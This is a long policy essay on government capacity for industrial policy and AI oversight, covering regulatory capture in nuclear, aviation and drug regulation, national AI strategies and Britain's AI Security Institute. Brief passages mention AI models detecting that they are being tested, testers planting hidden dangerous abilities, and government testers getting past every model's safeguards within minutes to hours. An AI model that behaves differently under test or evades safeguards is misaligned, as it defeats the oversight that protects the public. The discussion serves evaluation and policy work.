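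The finding fits the histories of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but it is far from proof that merit hiring causes growth. Growth can pay for a better civil service, or some third factor may improve both. The experts gave their ratings in the 1990s, when they already knew which economies had done well, and may have assumed that successful countries had good officials. With only 35 countries, it is hard to separate these possibilities. The study also measures the growth of whole economies, so it cannot show that merit hiring made industrial policy work.

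Philipp Barteska and Jay Euijung Lee came closer to answering that question in *Bureaucrats and the Korean Export Miracle* (2023). South Korea's export agency moved its managers between offices in different countries, which let Barteska and Lee compare exports to the same country under different managers. Exports did better under some managers than others, which is good evidence that individual officials mattered. But all the managers worked for the same agency, in a state already strongly committed to exporting.

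In *The Political Economy of Industrial Policy*, Juhász and Lane offer a more general explanation, which is that governments face both political and administrative limits. Politically, leaders may lack the incentive to choose policies that serve the public, or to keep them when powerful groups object. Administratively, officials may be unable to carry out the policy. A policy that exceeds either limit is likely to fail, so a weak state may do better with a simpler policy than with a copy of South Korea's.

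The next table uses the earlier model to show how large the difference could be. It keeps the industry with the severe market failure and changes only φ, the cost of running the policy. The numbers are again invented.

| Cost of running the policy (φ) | Growth with no subsidy | Growth with a subsidy of 0.6 | Growth with the best subsidy for that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% (subsidy of 0.6) |
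| 20 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.9% (subsidy of 0.3) |
| 30 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 4.6% (subsidy of 0.2) |

A subsidy that works well in the most capable state achieves nothing in the second and does harm in the third. All three states gain from some subsidy, but the less capable ones should attempt less. Nobody has measured φ for real governments, so the model can't be used to find a particular country's limit.

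Evidence from public research spending also suggests caution about copying past programs. American military research in the Second World War shaped where innovation happened for decades, but one study that Juhász and colleagues describe found that the whole long-run effect came from the 5 percent of places that had been most innovative in 1930. Research money may therefore work best where skilled people already are. However, Soviet planners built some research towns from scratch in thinly populated areas, and another study found that these towns often had lasting effects too.

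Juhász and colleagues argue that governments do not need to predict winners reliably as long as they can stop supporting losers. The US Department of Energy guaranteed loans to both Tesla, which survived and became enormous, and Solyndra, a solar company that failed. One failure in a portfolio of risky loans is acceptable. The worse mistake was to keep backing Solyndra long after it was clear that the company would not become viable. To avoid this, officials need clear targets, close monitoring, a procedure for withdrawing support, and enough political protection to use it.

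## Do lessons from building industries apply to overseeing them?

The governments in these histories wanted their companies to grow, and so did the companies. A regulator can't count on sharing an aim with the companies it oversees, so it is worth checking whether each feature of the successful chip programmes depended on that shared aim before copying it into AI oversight.

| Feature of successful programmes | Counterpart in AI oversight | Where the comparison breaks down |
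|---|---|---|
| Merit hiring | Skilled testers with secure careers | Developers want the same people and pay much more |
| Closeness to industry | Regular technical contact with developers | The tester may have to delay the developer's product |
| Performance conditions | Permission to release a model only if it passes safety tests | An unsafe model can pass |
| A pilot agency | One body that coordinates testing and rules | The same body may also have to promote AI |
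| Learning by doing | Testers who improve with each evaluation | They rarely find out what they missed |
| Patient money | Budgets that last several years | An overseer has no sales, and fees make it depend on developers |

Pay is a practical problem, and the CHIPS office showed that special hiring rules can ease it. Performance conditions and learning face a more basic problem, because both depend on someone finding out how well things are going.

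### No market for missed dangers

South Korea's officials could rely on foreign customers to judge the country's companies, but AI evaluations have no such customers. People who buy access to a model can tell whether it is useful, but not whether a tester missed its ability to help someone make a weapon.

An invented example shows how little an outsider can learn from test results. Suppose one new model in five has a dangerous ability. An institute's test finds that ability with probability d and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is

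0.2(1 − d) / [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8].

Suppose 20 percent of models are dangerous and institutes never fail a safe one. A careful institute that catches 90 percent of dangerous models (d = 0.9) passes 82 percent of all models, and about 2 percent of those it passes are dangerous. A careless institute that catches 30 percent (d = 0.3) passes 94 percent, and about 15 percent of those are dangerous. Nobody can tell from the pass rates which institute is better without already knowing how many models are dangerous.

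Accidents would eventually expose the careless institute, though perhaps not for years. Suppose it tests 20 models a year, and each dangerous model it misses has a 5 percent chance of causing visible harm. There would be about an 87 percent chance that none of a year's models caused such harm, compared with 98 percent for the careful institute.

An overseer's mistakes are much easier to see when it is too cautious than when it misses a danger, because a developer whose launch is late will complain at once. The overseer therefore hears more about the first kind of mistake and may become more lenient, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

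Testers can create some of their own feedback. One team could train a model to have a dangerous ability and hide it, then check whether a second team finds it. This would give a rough estimate of d, but only for dangers that the first team thought to plant. Models can also detect many tests, so a good laboratory result may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Promoting and policing nuclear power

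From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission licensed commercial reactors while also paying to develop new ones. In 1961 it moved its regulatory staff into a separate branch, but both branches still answered to the same commissioners. In October 1974 President Ford signed a law breaking up the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate energy research agency began work in January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025). Conflict of interest was one reason for the breakup, but Congress also wanted to bring scattered energy research together during an energy crisis.

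The NRC (2014) credits the split with making American oversight credible, though it has an obvious interest in that view. But after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that the NRC still had some of the old promotional attitude. The split also gave the national laboratories to the research agency, so the regulator no longer shared an organisation with many of the government's best nuclear scientists.

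A later government can also weaken a regulator's independence without merging it with another agency. In June 2025 the White House dismissed an NRC commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* describes the dispute that followed over a remark attributed to an official from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. He reportedly expected the NRC to "rubberstamp" reactor designs the Department of Energy had already approved.

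Japan separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion only after a disaster. Its nuclear safety agency was part of METI, which also promoted nuclear power and was the successor to the ministry that organised the VLSI project. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2012 that the regulators and the plant's owner had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulators had not made the company deal with the risk.

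The inquiry called this regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. It blamed this partly on the regulators' lack of expertise. Japan then removed the most obvious conflict of interest by setting up a new regulator outside METI. But officials in any ministry will struggle to challenge a company that knows much more than they do.

The form of regulation also matters. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a separate inquiry ten years after the disaster, describes a "homework style" in which the regulator sets tasks and treats a company that passes them as safe. It contrasts this with American rules that set an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and let the company choose how to meet it. A fixed list of AI tests would be a form of the homework style. Setting objectives avoids equating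 passing tests with being safe, but it requires more expertise because officials have to judge a method that the company designed.

Many governments are now promoting AI while deciding how to regulate it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays critical of the industry, finds that support for AI often goes with weak regulation. In one of the essays, Max von Thun argues that the wish for European AI champions led some policymakers to undermine the EU's AI Act. The US Commerce Department funds chip factories and also houses the country's AI testing centre. None of this proves that developers have captured a testing body, but the nuclear cases suggest that the officials who judge a model's safety should not also be responsible for the industry's growth.

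### Boeing's role in approving its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American aircraft design. By law it can delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the company still pays them. The FAA has done this for more than 50 years, because manufacturers know their aircraft best and the agency has limited staff. Other countries do it too.

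In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered the software on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

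Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA raised important problems inside the company but did not report them to the FAA, in several cases because no rule required it. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the employees representing the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure". Senior FAA managers also sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts. The committee calls the result regulatory capture.

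Borrowing staff from companies is a much better way to build a technology than to oversee it. The engineers in Japan's VLSI laboratory stayed tied to their own companies, and those ties helped the work. In aircraft certification, the same kind of ties meant that people acting for the regulator depended on the company they were checking.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican leaders objected to it (Fortune, 2020). Good Morning America reported that the FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, insisted the certification system was not broken but accepted that it could improve. He had some evidence for this, since American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. Heavy delegation was also normal. In 2018, four manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

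The share of work a regulator delegates is therefore a poor guide to safety. Which tasks it delegates matters more. The FAA was supposed to handle new and safety-critical designs itself, but the committee found that it had delegated some work on the MAX that it should have kept.

The excellent safety record also made the problem harder to see, because it reflected many aircraft that had been flying for years and could not show whether the FAA was examining the newest one properly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thinks the record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. Both argued afterwards that the MAX had met the rules, to which the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, replied that "it was compliant and not safe".

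Penalties had done little to change Boeing's behaviour. In 2015 it settled a series of earlier enforcement cases for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits exceeded $80 billion over the period when most of the violations occurred. A regulator with legal authority still needs penalties large enough to affect a company's decisions, and setting them that high may be difficult for AI developers of similar size.

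### Drug companies that pay for their own reviews

In the late 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took an average of 29 months to review a new drug, mainly because it was short of money. The delays lost companies sales and kept patients, including people with AIDS, waiting for treatments. In 1992 the companies agreed to pay fees if the FDA committed to faster reviews. In 2025 the fees made up over 70 percent of the FDA's budget for human drugs (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*).

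User fees sped up the FDA's drug reviews. ASPE's *FDA User Fees* (2023), a review of the evidence by the US health department's policy office, cites a study by Daniel Carpenter and others in which every 100 extra staff cut review times by 3.3 months. That study concluded that the amount of funding mattered more than its source. Another study estimated that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, compared with 56,000 lost to side effects. This is a strong point in favour of the fees, but the estimate dates from 2008 and counts losses only from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

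Faster reviews also had a drawback. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that FDA approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. An earlier account from the Harvard News Office (2008) reported that these drugs were two to three times as likely to leave the market for safety reasons as those approved in the months after a deadline. Differences between the drugs may explain some of this, but one would expect the most difficult cases to miss the deadline, which weakens that explanation.

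The FDA's deadlines were a performance condition on the regulator. They measured speed because it is easy to measure, whereas the quality of the agency's decisions took years to show up in withdrawals and safety warnings. *Models for financing the regulation of pharmaceutical promotion* argues that a regulator's funding should never depend on targets like these. Researchers could eventually check the quality of the FDA's decisions using approvals going back to 1950, but AI testers don't yet have a comparable record.

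The fees also give companies regular influence over how the FDA works. Congress must renew them every five years, after closed talks between the FDA and industry. The latest talks took 127 sessions, Orelli (2026) reports in *BIO 2026*. The FDA held its sixth consultation meeting with consumer and other public groups in April 2026 (FDA, 2026). Even these meetings are not very independent of industry, since Ziaks and colleagues found that 45 of 54 attendees in the previous round had ties to drug companies, though their count included collaborations as well as financial ties.

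The FDA cannot easily walk away from these talks. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains that the current fees expire in September 2027 and that the agency needs a new law to keep collecting them. Critics at Yale want to reform the fee system, not abolish it. RAPS's *Yale experts urge reforming, not gutting PDUFA* reports their view that the FDA needs the fees to keep enough staff.

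Fees for AI testing would probably create more dependence than drug fees do, because there are far fewer frontier developers than drug companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that developers pay into a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies. Auditors would then have less reason to please a developer in the hope of more work. But the fees would be optional, so a developer that disliked the system could stay out. A compulsory fee, set by a formula that companies do not renegotiate, would be safer.

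### The cost of keeping a distance

Some people would instead conclude from these cases that regulators need to be closer to industry. Japan's nuclear officials knew too little to stand up to the companies. The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers because they understood the aircraft, and the system usually worked. If a government banned its AI testers from dealing closely with developers, the testers might soon be running outdated tests on models they did not understand. Nuclear advocates also complain that strict regulation can delay useful technology. Reviewers with little practical knowledge may ask for more evidence simply because they cannot judge what they have.

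This is a good argument for contact with companies, but a much weaker one for letting them do the regulator's work. The CHIPS office gained inside knowledge by hiring from industry under conflict-of-interest rules, without leaving the decisions to the companies. An AI institute could do the same and have one team work with developers while another decides what the results mean. Evans's idea of embedded autonomy still applies, but an overseer needs more autonomy than a ministry that awards research grants.

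Strict rules on shares and later employment make experts harder to recruit. Someone with valuable stock in an AI company may turn down a government job rather than sell it, and a long ban on returning to industry would put off others. A government that wants both expertise and independence will probably have to pay its staff more.

### Which lessons carry over

The lesson about merit hiring applies to oversight almost unchanged. It may matter more there, because a regulator without its own experts has to trust the company's. The lesson about stable funding also applies, as long as the money does not come with targets that industry helped to set. But stable funding does not guarantee stable staffing. ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) reports that the government cut about 3,500 FDA posts, nearly a fifth of the total, even though fees paid for roughly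 70 percent of drug review.

Testers should work closely enough with developers to get information and technical help, but should not leave them to decide whether a model is safe. A pilot agency can coordinate testing and rules if a different part of government promotes AI. Splitting these roles need not stop a government from acting, since South Korea's memory-chip programme managed without a single coordinating ministry. Learning by doing works for oversight only if testers look for their own mistakes, by planting dangers for tests to find, repeating each other's work and monitoring models after release.

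Export-style performance conditions do not carry over to oversight. Governments can still make a developer pass safety tests before it releases a model, but a pass is much weaker evidence than a sale to a customer who could have bought elsewhere. Judging the testers by how many models they examine or how quickly they finish would be worse, because they could meet both targets by looking less carefully.

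## Which promises in national AI strategies have been carried out?

By the end of 2025, 95 countries had published a national AI strategy, according to *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. Far fewer have reported on their progress. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* gives Australia, Britain, Canada, France and Germany as examples of countries that have. Canada's first report appeared in 2023, six years after its strategy. The most detailed outside check comes from the EU, whose auditors found that most of the early research money arrived, but much of the rest was late or missing.

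### What the documents contain

Benjamin Faveri and Brie Bhasin, who counted the 95 strategies, analysed 74 of them. They listed the goals, approaches and principles they found, then reread every strategy and recorded which of these it contained, copying out the passage that supported each decision. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) uses a smaller sample but also covers action plans and budget documents. Two people coded each document separately and agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The paper gives its sample size only as 15 to 20, but it was probably 20, because the paper's table lists 20 strategies and its percentages are all multiples of five.

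| Share of strategies with | Faveri and Bhasin (74 strategies) | Azin and Zandhessami (probably 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Support or funding for research | 96% | 95% |
| Ethical AI as a principle or goal | 92% | 85% |
| Plans for new institutions | No figure | 70% |
| National security as a goal | 20% | 45% |
| Human rights as a goal | 31% | No figure |

Nearly every government promises to support research and ethical AI. The two samples differ most on national security, perhaps because major powers make up a larger share of the smaller one. Promises about ethics often lack substance. Azin and Zandhessami found that governments usually explained their economic goals in more detail than their ethical ones, and fewer than 30 of the 74 strategies in the larger sample focused on legislation.

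Neither analysis shows how many governments plan to test advanced models. Faveri and Bhasin used categories for "safety and security" and for standards, but none for model testing, budgets, deadlines or responsible bodies. They suggest adding AI safety frameworks in future work because newer strategies emphasize them more. The newest document in the other analysis's table is Britain's strategy of September 2021, published two years before the first AI safety institutes were set up.

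There is a little more evidence on money and targets. Twenty national authorities replied to a survey for the European Court of Auditors' *L'UE face au défi de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), and nine of their countries had set multi-year targets for public AI spending. Only three EU countries, Finland, France and Hungary, had chosen indicators for judging the results of their strategies.

### Why a promise is weak evidence

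When almost every government makes a promise, the promise doesn't show which of them will keep it. If half of the 74 governments go on to fund research properly, and all of those had promised to, then 37 of the 71 governments that made the promise will have kept it. That is 52 percent, compared with the 50 percent someone would have guessed without reading any of the strategies.

Omissions are hard to interpret too, because governments often put budgets and legal powers in other documents. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) therefore compare seven countries and the EU on their laws, strategies, guidance and funding programmes together, and tie each score to a specific provision. This is a fairer way to compare policies, but it still measures what governments have on paper, and the researchers do not claim to measure enforcement or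 outcomes.

Even a detailed plan does not ensure that anyone can check whether its promises were kept. Argentina's 2019 plan has 79 actions and more than 70 indicators, but an indicator is only useful if someone collects the figures. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* compares other countries' strategies and narrows 56 possible indicators for Brazil to 30 that the country could feasibly track.

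### What the EU's auditors found

The European Commission published its first AI plan in 2018 and revised it in 2021. It wanted public and private AI investment in the EU to total €20 billion over 2018–20 and €20 billion a year over the following decade. It also promised money from the EU's own budget and asked every member state to write a strategy. The auditors compared these promises with what had happened by about 2023.

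| Promise | Planned | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| EU money for AI research and innovation, 2018–20 | €1.5 billion | €1.4 billion |
| EU money for AI, 2021–22 | €2.0 billion | €1.4 billion |
| Facilities for testing AI products | €1.5 billion | €110.8 million committed |
| National strategies by June 2019 | Every member state | Ten member states |
| "Adopt AI", a programme for the public sector | Launch in 2021 | A study instead |
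| Reviews of progress | Every year | No annual reviews |

The auditors blame the 2021–22 shortfall mainly on a late start. The EU did not adopt Horizon Europe, its main research programme, until April 2021, and the first detailed work programme followed in June. This left officials little time to sign AI grants that year, and they signed very few.

In its reply to the audit, the European Commission (2024) says that it made more than €3 billion available in 2021–22, which would put it well ahead of plan. That figure is the money on offer in its calls for proposals, under a label that covers uses of AI in any field. The auditors counted signed grants, which they found by searching project titles for terms such as "machine learning". They probably missed projects that used AI without naming it in the title, which would make their figure too low. It is still the better guide to delivery, because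 money on offer has not yet funded any projects.

The testing facilities fell much further short. They let companies try out AI products in realistic settings, such as healthcare and farming, and have little to do with looking for dangerous abilities in frontier models. The EU had committed only 7 percent of the planned money, to four facilities. The 2021–27 budget still had years to run, so more could follow, but the delay meant that the facility for manufacturing would be fully open for only about three of its project's five years.

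Weak coordination was another reason for the poor results. The 2018 plan had 60 measures, and the Commission's own were generally more specific than those for member states. An expert group of national officials was the only body coordinating the plans, but it lacked a full mandate and never reviewed most of the research programme. No EU body was responsible for coordinating AI projects, and the EU paid for three separate classifications of AI technology. As with the EU's chip target, nobody had settled how much each country would contribute.

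A government can also meet a badly chosen target. Total AI investment in the EU exceeded the target for 2018–20, but the gap with the United States more than doubled, to over €10 billion. The Commission had no documented analysis behind the target and no agreed way to measure it. Some of the money also did not serve its intended purpose. The auditors checked 20 companies funded by a scheme for innovative AI and blockchain businesses and found that 60 percent had not shown any radical innovation in AI, and about half were outside the EU.

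The European Commission argues that such projects take time and that the auditors looked too early. It says its AI facilities were fully operational by March 2024 and it began work on a better monitoring system with the OECD in 2023. This defence is partly convincing, because several programmes did speed up after a slow start. But the Commission could have collected figures on results from the beginning, however late the programmes were. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed that the spending needed measurable targets, provided they did not create extra work for the people running the projects.

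The audit shows how well the EU kept its promises to build an AI industry. It did not cover the AI Act, so it is only indirect evidence of the EU's ability to oversee that industry.

Since the audit, the EU has made much larger promises. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the Commission launched InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and the Commission said it would add €50 billion. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026) calls this ten times the 2018 target, which is true of the target for 2018–20. But the later target of €20 billion a year would also come to €200 billion over a decade, so how ambitious the new figure is depends on how quickly the money arrives.

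Outsiders will struggle to tell which promises have been carried out. Warso and Keseru tried to trace EU spending on AI and found no consistent method for labelling it across the budget. Published totals often mix actual spending with future commitments and political pledges, and nobody can reliably separate new money from old. Two years earlier, the auditors had recommended labelling AI research spending across the whole EU budget.

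### Canada's 2026 strategy

Canada released a new strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) describes the strategy's main commitments. The government promises free AI training for everyone in Canada, and up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people by 2031. It also wants 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12.2 percent in mid-2025.

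It is too early to know whether Canada will keep these promises, but some will be easier to check than others. The business target has a number, a date and a starting point, and would require adoption to rise by an average of more than 5 percentage points a year. The EU has a similar goal of 75 percent by 2030, up from 8 percent in 2021. But companies may adopt AI simply because it becomes cheaper and more useful, so reaching Canada's target would not show that its policy worked. The jobs promise is hard to break because almost any number counts as "up to 90,000". The training offer does not specify how many people will finish a course or learn anything from it.

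Das and colleagues also had a language model play 3,200 Canadians, based on survey data, and rate 20 of the strategy's policies. Almost all the support ratings were in the upper half of the scale, but only 36 percent of the effectiveness ratings were. Because the model generated these ratings, they aren't evidence of what Canadians think. If real voters felt the same way, though, a government could gain support by announcing a policy that few people expected to work.

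### Why governments adopt forms without function

John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a general explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). A factory survives by selling products that customers can judge. A school's work is much harder to measure, so outsiders judge it partly by whether it has the features they expect, such as qualified teachers and an approved curriculum. Organisations like this adopt the expected features to win trust and money. If those features do not help with the daily work, staff carry on much as before, and the formal structure becomes separate from what people do, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Such organisations also tend to avoid close inspection, because it might expose the gap.

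National AI strategies fit this account quite well. It is much easier to check whether a government has a strategy than whether it is ready for advanced AI. In its reply to the auditors, the European Commission wrote that its 2018 plan had "succeeded by achieving the adoption of 23 national AI strategies". The plan did ask for those strategies, but their adoption is not evidence that Europe can build or oversee AI.

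Isomorphic mimicry, or copying form without function, is a similar problem in governments. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews stress that donors and international bodies often reward a new law or agency before it has achieved anything, so a government can keep getting support without improving. The officials may be sincere, since it is natural to copy a successful country when nobody knows what will work. *Building State Capability* (2017), by the same researchers, recommends starting with a specific local problem, trying small solutions and keeping the ones that work. A government new to AI safety could, for example, have three engineers test one model for one danger before it designs a national institute.

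African national strategies may be an example of this copying. Faveri and Bhasin found that they closely match the African Union's continental strategy, and suggested that governments with little AI expertise used it as a template. But the African Union adopted its strategy only in July 2024, after Mauritius, Rwanda and others had published theirs, so the national strategies may have partly shaped the continental one. Countries with similar problems may also reach similar answers independently. Similar documents are therefore weak evidence of mimicry unless governments also fail to carry them out.

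Some promises are broken for reasons other than decoupling. The EU underspent in 2021–22 mainly because a law was late, and spending on some programmes later rose. A programme that is merely late eventually gets staff and money, while one that exists mainly for show can go on for years without either.

### When an announcement leads to a budget

Announcements can also help create the capacity they describe. Tran cites Bareis and Katzenbach, who argue that national strategies help bring about particular versions of AI by giving companies and public bodies roles. A strategy may also give researchers and officials a reason to organise, and they can then press for money.

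Canada is a good example of a country that carried out its AI strategy. Its 2017 budget gave C$125 million to the first national AI strategy, which CIFAR, a research organisation, ran and which supported AI institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The 2021 budget promised up to C$443.8 million more over ten years. In 2024 the government announced a further C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$50 million for a new AI safety institute, and CIFAR now runs part of that institute's research. Hardly anyone in government was planning an AI safety institute in 2017, but when Canada wanted one, it already had an organisation that knew the researchers. Germany also raised its planned AI spending, from €3 billion to €5 billion, two years after its first strategy.

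Canada's first strategy came with money and an organisation to spend it. The institutes it funded then had staff and students who would lose out if the funding stopped. A strategy without funding gives nobody a comparable reason to defend it. But beneficiaries defend their own interests, so a strategy that funds AI companies and university laboratories may build strong support for more research money and none for testing the companies' models.

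### What to check in a strategy

| | Likely to be working | Likely to be symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named body with staff and the power to act | A working group with no clear mandate |
| Money | Yearly spending, with new money shown separately | A large total that mixes public budgets with private pledges |
| Target | A result the government can influence and could fail to reach | "Up to" a number, or a trend that would probably continue anyway |
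| First deadline | Within the current government's term | After the next election |
| Reporting | Regular public figures that auditors can check | Occasional reports on the government's own successes, or none |
| Advanced AI | Which models the government will test, how it will get access and who will act on the results | A general commitment to safe or trustworthy AI |

These signs are better for spotting weak commitments than for predicting success. The EU's 2018 plan named amounts and dates, but the Commission still missed many of them. Some apparent weaknesses may also have innocent explanations, such as a budget set out in a separate law or secrecy about security work. Funding is probably the best thing to check early, since a testing team cannot hire engineers without it.

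Governments that have already published a strategy are easier to judge because readers can look up what happened to each promise in it. If the new strategy repeats an old promise with a later date and no explanation, there is little reason to expect a different result.

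## How did Britain build a government institute that can test advanced AI?

Britain's 2021 AI strategy did not plan for a body to test frontier models. The government created such a body two years later, starting with money and a few experts and putting off legislation. By 2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 models. It is probably the best example of working capacity among the world's AI safety institutes, but it still cannot require developers to submit models for testing.

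### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. By his account, the science department then had one full-time frontier AI researcher. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Leading developers agreed at the summit to let governments test their models before release.

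The institute gained access to developers' models slowly. In 2024 a parliamentary committee was concerned by reports that some developers had not provided models for testing before release, according to Computer Weekly. By July 2026 the institute had access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to the science department's annual report (DSIT, 2026).

The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told MPs that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute also began working with the defence ministry's laboratory. AI Now's *Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interpreted this as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that the models themselves have security weaknesses. But the institute has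 continued its broader safety research, studying whether models behave as their developers intend and how to control them if they do not.

The British institute kept growing after Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024, whereas America's CHIPS office lost much of its staff to a change of government. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, has credited Sunak with creating a "global asset". Several senior scientists have left, but the institute has so far kept enough expertise to continue testing.

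### Money, pay and public computers

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year. The government has allocated £240 million for 2026–30, an average of £60 million a year. If the two figures cover the same costs, that is a cut of about 9 percent before inflation. But four years of funding is unusually secure for a young public body, and it lets managers offer long-term work.

The institute has advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, much of it paid as an allowance on top of an ordinary civil-service salary. Pay for policy and legal staff in the European offices of leading AI companies starts at about the top of this range. The institute therefore can't compete on pay alone, but it can offer researchers early access to models from several rival companies, which no single developer could.

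Even if 100 technical staff all earned the top rate, their pay would total £14.5 million a year and leave most of the institute's budget for other staff, contractors, research grants and tests.

The institute has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. That figure is the cost of the whole national programme, so it is a poor guide to how much computing time the testers get. One of the computers is Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, which the government had already announced when it published DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* in 2023. It opened in July 2025. Public computers can't run a model whose developer keeps it on its own servers, as most leading American developers do. They are more useful for research and for testing open-weight models, which anyone can download.

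### Hiring without the usual competition

British law normally requires the civil service to fill jobs through fair and open competition. This protects against favouritism but takes time. The experts the institute wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

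The Commission, which regulates civil-service hiring, can exempt appointments from open competition when the civil service's needs justify it. In 2024 the science department argued that the institute had to start quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills. The Commission responded with an experiment it calls "class approvals". It agreed in advance that the institute could fill a small number of jobs of a certain type without a full competition. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews.

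In return, the institute had to report on its use of these approvals, and the Commission checked that it met the conditions. The Commission also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. As the institute's processes and reporting improved, the Commission allowed it more exceptions. The Commission has since made similar arrangements with other organisations.

This hiring scheme looks like a good model for other governments. The institute could hire as quickly as it needed to, and the regulator could have refused to expand the scheme if the early appointments had gone badly. But the evidence comes from the Commission's account of its own policy, which gives no figures for how many people the institute hired this way or how long hiring took.

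The exceptions are also meant to bring in specialists for a fixed period. A future government could therefore shrink the institute quietly by letting appointments expire, without dismissals like those at the CHIPS office.

Many of the institute's leaders came from the companies it tests. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI and was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute therefore has to manage conflicts of interest.

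People also move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public research funder. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, calls this a clear conflict of interest. Her complaint is about ARIA, but the institute recruits from the same small group of people.

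### What the institute has produced

The institute's most widely used product is Inspect, free software for running AI tests. A tester supplies a set of problems, the tools a model may use and a method for scoring its answers. Inspect then gives the problems to one or more models and records each step they take, so other researchers can repeat the test or check it for mistakes. METR, an American non-profit evaluator, moved its tests from its own software to Inspect. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also used it. Both could have chosen other software, so their use of Inspect is better evidence of its quality than the institute's own description.

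In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. Models completed about 10 percent of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. The institute's testers also found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, but this was getting harder. They needed 10 minutes to find a general method of getting past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for a model released six months later.

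Such trends help a government prepare, but it cannot judge from them, or from the number of models tested, whether a particular company's next model is safe. Narayan (2025), in a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, put the number tested at over 30 in October 2025, and DSIT gave almost the same figure nine months later.

The changes developers have made are better evidence that testing matters. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. Anthropic said it had restructured part of its safeguards because of a weakness that government testers found. The companies made these changes voluntarily and chose what to disclose about them. Even so, they acted on the findings, which most evaluation bodies never achieve.

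The AI Security Institute has also measured how quickly dangerous abilities spread from closed models to open-weight ones. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A government that learns about a dangerous ability in a closed model may therefore have less than half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

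### Why cheap tests can mislead

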